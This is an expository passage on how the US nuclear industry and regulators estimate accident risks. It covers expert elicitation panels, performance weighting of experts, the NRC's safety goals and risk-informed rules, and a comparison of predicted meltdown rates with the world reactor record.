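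The guidelines set out four levels of study. At the lower levels, a technical integrator reviews the evidence and represents the range of scientific opinion. At Level 4, the most expensive, a facilitator leads a panel of experts through workshops and interviews. The experts may explain the model they favour, but their main task is to evaluate all the models, including those they reject. They then estimate what the whole community of specialists would believe if it had seen the same evidence. Independent reviewers follow the work from the start.

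Budnitz and colleagues asked the experts to agree that a probability distribution fairly represented the community's range of views, but did not expect them to agree on the science itself. When experts in the committee's trial workshops isolated the sources of their disagreements, they found that some of the disagreements had been unintended. One participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees."

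The committee preferred to weight experts equally but did not require it. It warned that an extreme and poorly supported estimate could outweigh all the others and give a mean that not even the extreme expert considered representative. If only one specialist in a hundred held such a view, the facilitator could give it a weight of 1/100 instead of the 1/5 it would get on a panel of five. In the example of four experts at 10^−5 and one at 10^−3, this reduces the mean from 2.1 × 10^−4 to 2 × 10^−5, half of which still comes from the fifth expert.

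This kind of reweighting has a bias that the committee did not discuss. Budnitz and colleagues advised facilitators not to bother reducing the weight of an expert whose estimate was unusually low, since it would hardly change the mean. That saves time and argument, but it means facilitators mainly scrutinise the experts with the highest estimates, so any mistakes they make in judging dissenters will tend to lower the estimated hazard.

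An accurate summary of scientific opinion can also be a poor estimate of the hazard. If 99 of 100 specialists rely on the same mistaken assumption, giving the dissenter a weight of 1/100 reflects the community's views but produces a bad estimate of the danger. One alternative is to weight experts by how well they do on questions with known answers.

The National Research Council panel praised the facilitator's role and the workshops, but doubted that experts could judge the views of the whole informed community on every issue. It found some of the statistical methods more sophisticated than the data justified, and suggested that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using formulas. The panel had also asked the committee to document how it had drawn its lessons from past studies. The committee's final report cited only the Livermore and EPRI studies and gave few details.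 This omission matters because the committee based its central claim, that procedure caused the disagreements, on past studies.

### One model for regulators and industry

The two studies of the 1980s remained in use for decades. EPRI's *Assessment of a Performance-Based Approach for Determining Seismic Ground Motions* (2005) notes that the NRC's guide for new sites still relied on results published in 1989 and 1994. In 2012 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI replaced both studies' earthquake sources with a joint model. The NRC's *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities* describes a Level 3 study, in which a team of 12 evaluated the evidence directly instead of combining a separate panel's answers. Workshops covered the data, competing interpretations and feedback on early results, and the team tested the model at seven sites.

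The project took four years and cost $7 million, according to Power Magazine. After it, the regulator and the industry no longer had different numbers for the same reactor, but they also lost the comparison that had exposed the problem with Livermore's questionnaire. If there had been only one study in the 1980s, its users would have had less reason to look for such an error. Some of the specialists had also been involved in the earlier work. Kevin Coppersmith, who led the 2012 team, had been a member of the 1997 committee, and the team included Robin McGuire, a critic of the fifth expert's model. Their experience was valuable, but a small field has few other people who can provide an independent check.

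The joint model appeared less than a year after an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. The NRC urged the owners of 96 of the 104 US commercial reactors to use it to re-evaluate their seismic hazards. The model describes only where and how often earthquakes occur, so analysts also needed a ground-motion model and calculations of how the local soil changes the shaking. EPRI published an updated ground-motion model in 2013. In later hazard reports for individual plants, NRC staff kept the 2012 joint model's earthquake zones but replaced EPRI's ground-motion model with one from a newer project, NGA-East.

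The original SSHAC guidelines concentrated on Level 4, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) give more attention to Level 3 and add instructions for the two simpler levels. They also explain how to decide whether an old study needs replacing, revising or only refining. Analysts have used the SSHAC process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. In the United States, engineers are discussing whether new reactors could rely on the Geological Survey's national hazard model, last updated in 2023, with less work for each site. That model also provides a second estimate for the eastern plants, which can be compared with the joint one.

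## How experts' probabilities are collected, scored and combined

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and recording their reasons. Much of its structure exists to prevent mistakes like the one Livermore made in its first earthquake questionnaire, when it distorted the results by asking experts for the wrong numbers. Agencies have used elicitation for reactor meltdowns, volcanic eruptions and pipe breaks, but they still disagree about how to combine the answers and whether to test the experts first.

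### The steps of an elicitation

The NRC's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* divides elicitation into ten steps. It advises staff to collect data instead of opinions wherever they can. Otherwise, staff choose experts who cover the range of views in the field and declare any conflicts of interest. The experts give their own views, not their employers'.

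The organisers then define the quantity the experts will estimate. "The chance that a valve leaks" could refer to a drip or a rupture, in an hour or a year. In one NRC study of valves, the experts had different ideas of what counted as a common-cause failure. The agency's observers joined the discussion to clarify this, and the experts felt pressure from them.

The experts next receive training in probability and in common errors of judgment. One of these is anchoring, in which people start from a first guess and adjust it too little. To reduce it, interviewers ask for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate. They then ask each expert to imagine that the true value lies 10 or 15 per cent beyond one of these limits. If the expert can explain how that might happen, the limit should move.

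Each expert then gives a judgment with reasons, and the others challenge it. Taking turns keeps the most persuasive experts from dominating. As in the SSHAC guidelines, the experts may revise their judgments but do not have to agree, and independent reviewers follow the work.

Very small probabilities remain difficult to estimate. In the valve study, some leak rates were about 10^−8 per hour, or one leak per valve every 11,400 years. The experts had practised on questions with known answers, but the probabilities in those questions were far larger. In another NRC project, an expert said of the estimates, "I had no idea what they actually meant". Some colleagues left answers blank when they expected a probability to be tiny but not zero. After more training, their estimates became more consistent, but may not have become more accurate.

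### NUREG-1150 and its second attempt

NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 successor to WASH-1400, assessed severe accidents at five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. Reviewers of the 1987 draft called its polling of experts "seriously flawed", and the project team repeated it with seven new panels. Only one panel dealt with the events that lead to core damage. The others mainly considered what happens afterwards, for example at what pressure a containment building would fail.

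The experts studied the evidence for several weeks, then gave their distributions in private interviews. The analysts averaged these distributions with equal weights. For faults inside the plant, the study put the median core damage frequency at about 2 × 10^−5 per reactor-year for Surry and 2 × 10^−6 for Peach Bottom, compared with 6 × 10^−5 and 3 × 10^−5 in WASH-1400. It also estimated much less harm outside the plant than WASH-1400 did.

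Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis group, chaired a review of the second draft, and Rasmussen was one of the reviewers. Taylor (1990) sent their findings to the NRC's commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*. The reviewers considered the new procedure an important advance on informal judgment but less defensible than a validated calculation. They thought the panels had too many analysts and too few engineers with practical experience. Many experts had to supply several thousand numbers each.

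Some questions also changed after the experts had answered. One panel estimated how a containment building would fail if pressure rose over hours. The project staff later needed estimates for a rise within seconds, so they extended the panel's answers without consulting the experts again.

For the seals on the main coolant pumps, the combined distribution had two sharp, widely separated peaks. The reviewers were uneasy that the experts disagreed so much about something engineers could determine by experiment.

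### The Yucca Mountain volcano panel

The US government planned to bury high-level nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Small volcanoes had erupted within 50 kilometres of the site in the past two million years or so, and another eruption might send magma through the waste. Federal rules allowed the Department of Energy to ignore an event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million per year.

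The department asked ten experts for the yearly chance that a dike (a sheet of rising magma) would cut through the repository. Analysts questioned each expert separately and combined the results, according to Geomatrix Consultants' *The Yucca Mountain probabilistic volcanic hazard analysis project*. Coppersmith describes the project as one of the first uses of the SSHAC approach. The panel's mean was 1.7 × 10^−8 per year, or about 1 in 60 million, according to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability*.

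This was only 1.7 times the cutoff, but it required the department to include volcanoes in its safety case. The panel's 90 per cent range spanned the cutoff, running from less than 1 in a billion to about 1 in 20 million.

The geological record could not show whether the rate was below the cutoff. The rock at the site is about 13 million years old, and geologists have found no dikes where the repository would go. If the rate is constant, the 3/N rule excludes only rates above about 2.3 × 10^−7 per year, or 23 times the cutoff. This is good evidence against one published estimate of 1 in a million per year, but it could not rule out lower rates that were still above the cutoff. The experts therefore had to use their judgment to estimate how often volcanoes form in the region and where the next one would appear. Published estimates of the regional rate were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million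 per year. At those rates, the panel's mean implies that between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60 new volcanoes would send a dike through the repository.

The experts had allowed for a few volcanoes buried under sediment, but a magnetic survey completed in 1999 suggested there might be more. Perry, Cogbill and colleagues stress in *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data* that the hazard estimate depends on knowing when and where past eruptions occurred. The department drilled into buried volcanic rock to find its age and convened a second panel, of eight experts.

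In 2008 this panel's mean estimate was about 3.1 × 10^−8 per year, or 1 in 32 million. The new evidence had less than doubled the estimate, which suggests that the first panel had missed little that the survey and drilling could reveal. The small change is weaker evidence that either estimate was right, because several experts served on both panels and no eruption had tested their assumptions.

### Pipe breaks and the choice of average

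American reactors must be able to survive the sudden break of their largest cooling pipe. The NRC wanted to revise this requirement to reflect how likely breaks of different sizes were, but the largest pipes had never broken. Tregoning, Abramson and Scott therefore collected estimates from a panel of 12 experts (*Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, 2008, usually cited as NUREG-1829).

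Some members first calculated failure rates for a few reference pipes, using service records and models of how cracks grow. The experts then estimated, in separate interviews, how much more or less often other pipes would fail. Such comparisons are easier than estimating a tiny probability directly, but an error in a reference rate can affect every answer. The analysts widened the ranges of experts who seemed overconfident. Their main results for pressurised-water reactors were as follows.

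| Size of break | Median chance per reactor-year | Mean chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3 inches | 3.4 × 10^−6 | 1.6 × 10^−5 |
| Over 7 inches | 3.1 × 10^−7 | 1.6 × 10^−6 |
| Over 14 inches | 1.2 × 10^−8 | 2.0 × 10^−7 |
| Over 31 inches | 1.2 × 10^−9 | 2.9 × 10^−8 |

The mean is about five times the median for the smaller breaks and 24 times for the largest, because the experts were less certain about breaks further from experience. WASH-1400 had used a median of 10^−4 for breaks over 6 inches at Surry, about 300 times the panel's median for breaks over 7 inches. The AEC's reviewers had thought that figure 10 to 100 times too high. The panel's estimates support the reviewers, though for the largest pipes the comparison is between two groups' judgments.

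These results also depend on the analysts' use of a geometric mean to combine the experts' estimates. If four experts estimate 10^−7 and a fifth estimates 10^−5, the geometric mean is 2.5 × 10^−7 and the ordinary average is 2.1 × 10^−6, about eight times higher. The geometric mean limits the influence of a single high estimate, but it is always lower than the ordinary average when experts disagree, so it can understate the expected frequency of breaks.

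The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (December 2004) recommended revising the draft before the NRC asked for public comment. *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report* (2005), by the outside reviewer Brothers, discussed other ways to combine the experts' judgments and asked for tests of how much the choice of method affected the results. The final version reported that ordinary averaging could give much higher mean frequencies, so readers could see how a mainly statistical choice affected the estimates.

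### Cooke's test for experts

Equal weighting treats every expert as equally reliable. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing whether they are, now known as the classical model. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. Analysts ask each expert seed questions from the expert's own field and compare the expert's probabilities with the answers, which the analysts already know or will learn later.

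An expert usually gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true values will fall in the lowest band, 45 per cent in each of the middle two, and 5 per cent in the highest.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. For N questions, analysts calculate

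2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where s is the share of true values that fell in a band, p is the share that should have, and Σ means adding the results for the four bands. They compare the total with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, the standard curve for judging mismatches of this kind. A score near 1 indicates a close match, and a score near 0 means that chance is a poor excuse.

Experts could pass this test by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution that covers all the experts' answers. Narrower ranges score higher. Analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, set it to zero if calibration is below a chosen cutoff, and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 100 per cent.

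Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions and the calibration cutoff is 0.05. An expert's result would be perfect if the four bands contained 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values.

| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1 | 75% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 25% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0 |

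For expert A, the sum is 0.044, and multiplying by 40 gives 1.78. A perfectly calibrated expert would get a higher value 62 per cent of the time. Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but half the true values fall outside them, when only a tenth should.

Suppose A puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000, B at 1 in 10,000 and C at 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 2,700, and C's estimate accounts for 90 per cent of it. With performance weights, the average is about 1 in 31,000. If A and C swapped estimates, the performance-weighted average would rise to about 1 in 1,300. With performance weights, a pessimist's influence therefore depends on test results, not on how many experts share the view.

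### Do performance weights work better?

Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate on the seed questions. This is a strong reason to test experts, however an analyst then weights their answers.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned whether performance weights would still do better on new questions, though his sample was too small to settle this.

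A fairer test is cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the combined forecast on the others. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and repeated the test for every possible split of that size. They scored each combined forecast by multiplying its accuracy by its information, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favourable to performance weights would be about 0.001.

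Performance weights earned a higher combined score on the unseen questions because their ranges were narrower. They had about twice the information of equal weights, but only about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy. That may suit someone forecasting next year's fish stocks, but a regulator who fears underestimating a disaster might prefer the wider, better calibrated distribution from equal weights. The combined score is therefore not enough to decide which weights to use.

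The tests are also short, with 369 seed questions across the 33 studies, or about 11 each. Suppose an expert's 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only 70 per cent of the time. On 11 questions, that expert still has nearly a one in three chance of giving no more than two ranges that miss the true answer. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 9 per cent chance of missing three or more. Small differences in weight may therefore reflect luck. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, also warn that the method demands careful preparation, and writing good seed questions is part of that work.

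### Ordinary questions and rare events

A seed question might ask for the concentration of a gas that scientists measured downwind of a test release. An expert can answer many such questions well and still be wrong about a pipe break with a probability of 10^−8, because experts get regular feedback on gas measurements but none on such breaks. Seed questions also do not reveal what an expert has overlooked.

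The usual percentiles also provide little information about extremes. By the 3/N rule, an analyst would need about 3,000 questions with no true value above an expert's 99.9th percentile to show that this happens at most once in 1,000 questions.

One reply is that failing the test is more informative than passing it. If half the true answers to questions in an expert's own field fall outside the expert's ranges, a regulator has little reason to trust their ranges on harder questions. Weighting experts equally does not avoid the problem, since it relies on the same untested judgments about rare events.

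Analysts can also ask experts about the parts of a rare event, a use of judgment the Lewis group had approved. A volcanologist can estimate the age of a buried lava flow before anyone drills into it, and an engineer can predict the pressure at which a model reactor containment will burst. Seed questions can test both skills, but not how the analyst combines the parts.

Some small probabilities can be checked against pooled records, although no comparable record exists for magma reaching a waste repository. If 10,000 valves run for ten years and each leaks at a rate of 10^−8 per hour, their owners should record about nine leaks. Questions based on such records would test whether experts can tell 10^−8 from 10^−6. After its valve study, the NRC similarly recommended that experts practice with probabilities closer to those it wanted them to estimate.

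## How probabilities entered nuclear rules

In January 1979 the NRC told its staff not to base decisions mainly on the probabilities in WASH-1400. After the accident at Three Mile Island that March, both official inquiries recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), according to a policy statement in the Federal Register (1995). *Failing the Grade*, a critique published by the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lochbaum, 2000), quotes Robert Bernero of the NRC as saying in 1983 that the nuclear community had been preoccupied with using PRA to show that reactors were safe enough, and had neglected the uses of PRA that had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island.

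### The 1986 safety goals

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, proposed the first trial safety goals in 1980. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the proposal. The committee wanted limits on dangerous conditions inside the reactor, on each neighbour's risk and on the total number of deaths. It also wanted one large accident to count for more than many small ones with the same combined death toll. It suggested raising the number of deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths.

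The commissioners tried out a preliminary policy from 1983 and adopted the final one in August 1986. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives show whether plants meet these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents.
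- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

Later industry guidance, which the NRC endorsed, puts these limits at 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. They imply that the yearly risk of death from other causes is about 1 in 2,000 for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer. The commissioners also chose to compare mean estimates with the objectives, whereas Rasmussen's team had reported medians.

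Neither objective limits the size of a disaster. Both allow a plant with 100,000 neighbours to expose each of them to the same risk as a plant with 1,000, although its expected death toll would be 100 times higher. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective did not depend on how many people were affected. The first objective covers only people within a mile of a plant. If 1,000 people lived that close to each of 100 plants, it would allow one prompt death every 20 years. Lochbaum misread the policy as allowing 95 deaths a year nationwide, which is 0.1 per cent of the number of Americans killed in accidents in 1997. But he was right that a plant capable of a catastrophe could still meet the goals if the catastrophe were rare enough.

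The goals also leave out contaminated land. NRC staff wrote in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how serious such contamination could be, but in 2000 they advised against setting a numerical goal for it because the models were too weak. After Fukushima, the advisory committee wanted to explore changing the rules, but in 2013 the commissioners decided only to update the cost-benefit guidance.

### From health risks to limits on the plant

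To compare a plant with the health objectives, analysts must model the accident, the weather, the evacuation and the radiation doses. The NRC therefore looked for simpler limits on the plant. In its 1986 policy, it suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". In 1993 NRC staff concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and they stopped trying to define the term.

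Regulators relied instead on core damage frequency. In 1990 the commissioners had called a value below 10^−4 per reactor-year (1 in 10,000) a very useful benchmark. In 1997 staff added large early release frequency, the rate of accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, and set its guideline at 10^−5 per reactor-year. A plant at that level meets the first health objective if such a release gives the average person living close to the plant at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying, since 10^−5/20 is 5 × 10^−7, the objective's limit.

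People living near reactors can be protected even if some meltdowns occur. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 10^−4 per year, the chance of at least one core damage accident in 30 years would be 26 per cent. Yet in the 1986 policy, regulators also promised to pursue "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would happen at an American plant.

None of these numbers is a legal limit. Travers (2001) told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy was not a regulation but had influenced the guidelines for backfits, which are new requirements for existing plants. If a backfit goes beyond what the law calls adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would make the plant substantially safer and that the added safety justifies the cost. The guidelines count a reduction of 10^−4 in core damage frequency as clearly substantial.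 In 1990 the commissioners refused to turn the numerical objectives into licensing standards because PRA results were still too uncertain.

### One change under Regulatory Guide 1.174

Owners often ask the NRC to change something it has already approved, such as how often they test a pump. Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, explains how they can use PRA to support the request.

Suppose a standby pump develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average. With monthly tests, a fault stays hidden for about half a month, so the pump is out of order 0.42 per cent of the time. With quarterly tests, this rises to 1.25 per cent, an increase of 1 in 120. If the plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an emergency in which only this pump can save the core, the change raises core damage frequency by

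(2 × 10^−4)/120 = 1.7 × 10^−6 per reactor-year.

Under the guide, an increase below 10^−6 is very small and normally acceptable. An increase between 10^−6 and 10^−5 is acceptable if the plant's total is below 10^−4. The NRC normally rejects larger increases. The table shows the result for four hypothetical plants.

| Present core damage frequency | Increase from the change | Result of the numerical test |
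|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^−5 | 8 × 10^−7 | Passes as a very small increase |
| 4 × 10^−5 | 1.7 × 10^−6 | Passes because the total is below 10^−4 |
| 1.2 × 10^−4 | 1.7 × 10^−6 | Fails because the total is already too high |
| 4 × 10^−5 | 1.7 × 10^−5 | Fails because the increase is too large |

The change must also pass a test for large early releases, with limits ten times lower. If one core damage accident in ten leads to such a release, the second plant's increase is 1.7 × 10^−7, which passes. But if the accident bypasses the containment building, as with the check valves at Surry, every core damage accident could cause a large early release. The increase is then 1.7 × 10^−6, and the change fails.

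*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) lists four other considerations that apply even when a change passes both tests: compliance with existing rules, defence in depth, safety margins and later monitoring. Defence in depth means keeping several barriers so that safety does not depend on any one of them. NRC staff could refuse the change if it left the plant relying too heavily on a single pump, however small the calculated increase. If they approved it, the owner would have to monitor whether the pump still failed about as rarely as the analysis assumed.

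### What the calculations found

In 1988 the NRC asked every plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and all of them chose to use PRA for these Individual Plant Examinations. Siu and colleagues report that such studies kept finding the same broad dangers, including fires, floods and the loss of all power, but that the most important accidents depended on details of each plant. At Callaway in Missouri, analysts found that the most likely route to core damage was a broken pipe flooding one room of electrical equipment. French analysts found that a reactor could be about as likely to suffer core damage while shut down as at full power, which led the NRC to study shutdown risk at two American plants.

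PRA findings also prompted the station blackout rule of 1988. It requires each plant to keep its core cool for a specified time after losing all alternating current, both from the grid and from its own generators. No American reactor had melted down this way, so the NRC was acting on a calculated danger. Fukushima later showed that the danger was real and that the rule was too modest. American plants typically had to cope for four to eight hours, but the blackout at Fukushima lasted for days.

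The rule on failure to shut down was based more on experience. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system failed twice in four days at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey because two circuit breakers did not open, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. This was the kind of common-cause failure that Epler had allowed for in 1969. The NRC's rule, issued in 1984, requires additional equipment independent of the normal shutdown system, such as a separate way to start the auxiliary feedwater.

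Analysts mostly calculate how much such rules reduce risk, but they can measure how often parts and systems fail. Siu and colleagues report that component failure rates from operating experience generally agreed with those in earlier PRAs. Estimates for whole systems agreed reasonably well for four of the five types compared, and the fifth had too little data. Experts' early guesses of how often accidents would start had been too high. According to Lochbaum's figures, reported violations of safety requirements fell from 2,895 in 1987 to 1,473 in 1997, though this may have had little to do with PRA.

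### The critique of 2000

Lochbaum opened one chapter with a remark from Stephen Hanauer, the official who had recruited Rasmussen: "You can make probabilistic numbers prove anything." The operating record was still far too short to confirm a core damage frequency below 10^−4. Measured failure rates agree with the assumed ones, which partly answers the objection. This agreement supports the inputs to a probabilistic risk assessment, but it doesn't show that the assessment includes every way an accident could happen.

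Some inputs were also doubtful. General Electric's reactors have a backup system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail. The owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania estimated that this system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. Lochbaum calculated that, at that rate, tests at all 35 such reactors would reveal one failure every 40 to 119 years. But owners reported three failures between December 1996 and August 1998, including one at Susquehanna in which both pumps were inoperable.

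Workers dismantling the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan found that a severed pipe had disabled the system for at least 13 years. Big Rock Point was an unusually small and old reactor, so its record is weak evidence about Susquehanna. But calculations like the one for the standby pump assume that each test finds any fault present, and the case shows that this assumption can be wrong.

Lochbaum also objected that PRAs assumed plants had no design errors, although owners had reported 3,540 of them between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. In 1999 Ashok Thadani, the NRC's research director, called this a recognised weakness and said design errors could not be treated as a matter of chance, because a plant either has one or does not. That is a poor reason to leave them out, because an analyst who does not know whether a plant has a hidden error can still give a subjective probability that it does.

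Another complaint was that similar plants had very different results. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway were built to the same blueprints, but a flood in the same room was one-tenth as likely to damage the core at Wolf Creek, according to the two owners' analyses. For a small pipe break, the results differed by a factor of 20. These gaps are strong evidence that the analysts' choices affected the results. Lochbaum's comparison of two reactors at Indian Point in New York is much weaker evidence, because their totals differed by only 27 per cent, well within the usual uncertainty of a PRA.

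Plant owners calculated their own risk estimates, so they had a reason to look hardest for errors that made a plant seem dangerous. The Tennessee Valley Authority first estimated a core damage frequency of 1 in 3,030 per reactor-year for its Watts Bar plant, more than three times the benchmark. It later revised this to 1 in 12,500, just below the benchmark. Lochbaum accused the owner of adjusting the answer, but he did not examine the individual revisions, some of which may have corrected real mistakes.

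When Lochbaum wrote, the NRC had neither issued nor endorsed a standard for PRA, and owners even defined core damage differently. The NRC has since endorsed industry standards and peer review. It maintains its own models of all operating commercial reactors, which give its staff a second estimate to compare with the owner's. Common standards should reduce differences like those between Wolf Creek and Callaway, but analysts who follow the same standard can also make the same mistake.

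### Using PRA to relax requirements

Lochbaum's most serious charge was that the NRC used these unreliable results mainly to relax requirements on plant owners. For instance, it let the owner of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. NRC staff had conceded in 1998 that it might be very difficult to show that the new approach would substantially increase safety.

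The NRC's policy partly supports the charge. In its 1995 statement, the NRC encouraged staff to use PRA to remove unnecessary requirements, while proposals for new ones still had to satisfy the backfit rule. An owner who wants to relax a requirement must show that the added risk is small, but the NRC must show that a new requirement brings a substantial benefit. A plant's risk could therefore rise through a series of changes, each too small for the NRC to justify reversing it under the backfit rule.

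Relaxing a rule does not always make a plant less safe. The NRC dropped some requirements for equipment to control explosive gas after an accident because PRAs showed that the equipment would not work in the accidents that mattered most. It also offered owners a less restrictive way to assess brittle reactor vessels after new studies found that cracking was much less likely than analysts had thought. The first change is easier to defend because it depends on whether the equipment would work, while the second depends more on the estimated probability of a rare failure.

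### Part 53 and Executive Order 14300

Core damage frequency suits reactors with solid fuel cooled by water, but means little for a design whose fuel is already molten. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to create a licensing route, which became known as Part 53, for any reactor technology. Meanwhile, the industry developed a method for advanced reactors that checks each design directly against the two health objectives, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020.

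NRC staff wrote the same objectives into their draft of Part 53, which would have made them legal requirements for plants licensed under it. The commissioners had them removed in 2024. Under the version they proposed that October, applicants would suggest their own measure of a plant's overall risk for the NRC to accept. The 1986 policy had not changed by August 2025, according to the NRC history.

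In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to overhaul its regulations and issue the final versions by November 2026. It also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the NRC to reduce to the legal minimum the advisory committee that had first proposed the safety goals.

The order could make the cancer objective easier to meet, although it set no new safety goals. The NRC calculates cancer risk by assuming that any dose of radiation, however small, adds risk in proportion to its size. The order required the agency to reconsider this model. If the NRC decided that doses below some threshold were harmless, the calculated number of cancers from the same accident would fall. A plant that had exceeded the limit of 2 × 10^−6 might then meet it without a design change. The new model would hardly affect the objective for prompt deaths,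 because only very high doses kill quickly.

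## Predicted accident rates against the record

The NRC's benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years is too low to check at a single plant. But the world's power reactors have together run for about 21,000 reactor-years, and several of their cores have melted. This record is long enough to rule out some of the accident rates that engineers and manufacturers have published, although the result depends on which accidents and reactors an analyst counts.

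### Counting the meltdowns

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, uses International Atomic Energy Agency records to give a total of 15,247 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2012. According to GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, 415 reactors are now operating. If about that many have run since 2012, the total in October 2026 is about 21,000 reactor-years. No power reactor has melted down since Fukushima in 2011.

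Most counts include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after one earthquake and tsunami. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count Fukushima once and add a 1967 accident at a power reactor in Scotland. They leave out a British military reactor at Windscale and experimental reactors in California, Michigan and Switzerland. Raju counts each Fukushima reactor separately and adds three smaller accidents, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The first Saint-Laurent accident melted only 50 kilograms of fuel. Siu and colleagues summarise a longer list by the physicist Thomas Cochran, which also includes two experimental reactors that had supplied electricity to the grid.

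| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting's list | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as three | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Raju's list | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Cochran's list | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Fukushima as three, among boiling-water reactors with similar containments | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |

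The highest rate in the table is eight times the lowest. Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the total reactor-years. This is correct for estimating how many reactors will be lost. But the usual statistical test assumes accidents are independent, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they should count as one event in that test.

Cochran got the rate of 1 in 630 by comparing the Fukushima reactors only with others of similar design. He chose this group because some of its reactors had just melted down, although comparing similar designs does seem fairer than pooling all of them. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the rate falls to 1 in 1,900. Even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a group with this much operating experience would have a 17 per cent chance of at least one accident.

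### What three accidents rule out

If accidents happen independently and analysts expect μ of them in a period, the number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the expected number in 15,000 reactor-years is 0.15. The probability is then 0.861 for no accidents, 0.129 for one, 0.010 for two and 0.0005 for three or more. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 1.5, and the probability of three or more is 0.19.

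| Independent accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | Probability if the rate is 1 in 100,000 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.0005 | 0.19 |
| 4 or more | 0.00002 | 0.07 |
| 6 or more | 1 × 10^−8 | 0.004 |

The last row matches Raju's list with Fukushima counted once. On any of these counts, the average rate was almost certainly above 1 in 100,000. Whether it was above 1 in 10,000 depends on whether the small partial meltdowns count. Extending the record to 21,000 reactor-years without another accident raises the probabilities in the first row to 0.0013 and 0.35, but changes neither conclusion.

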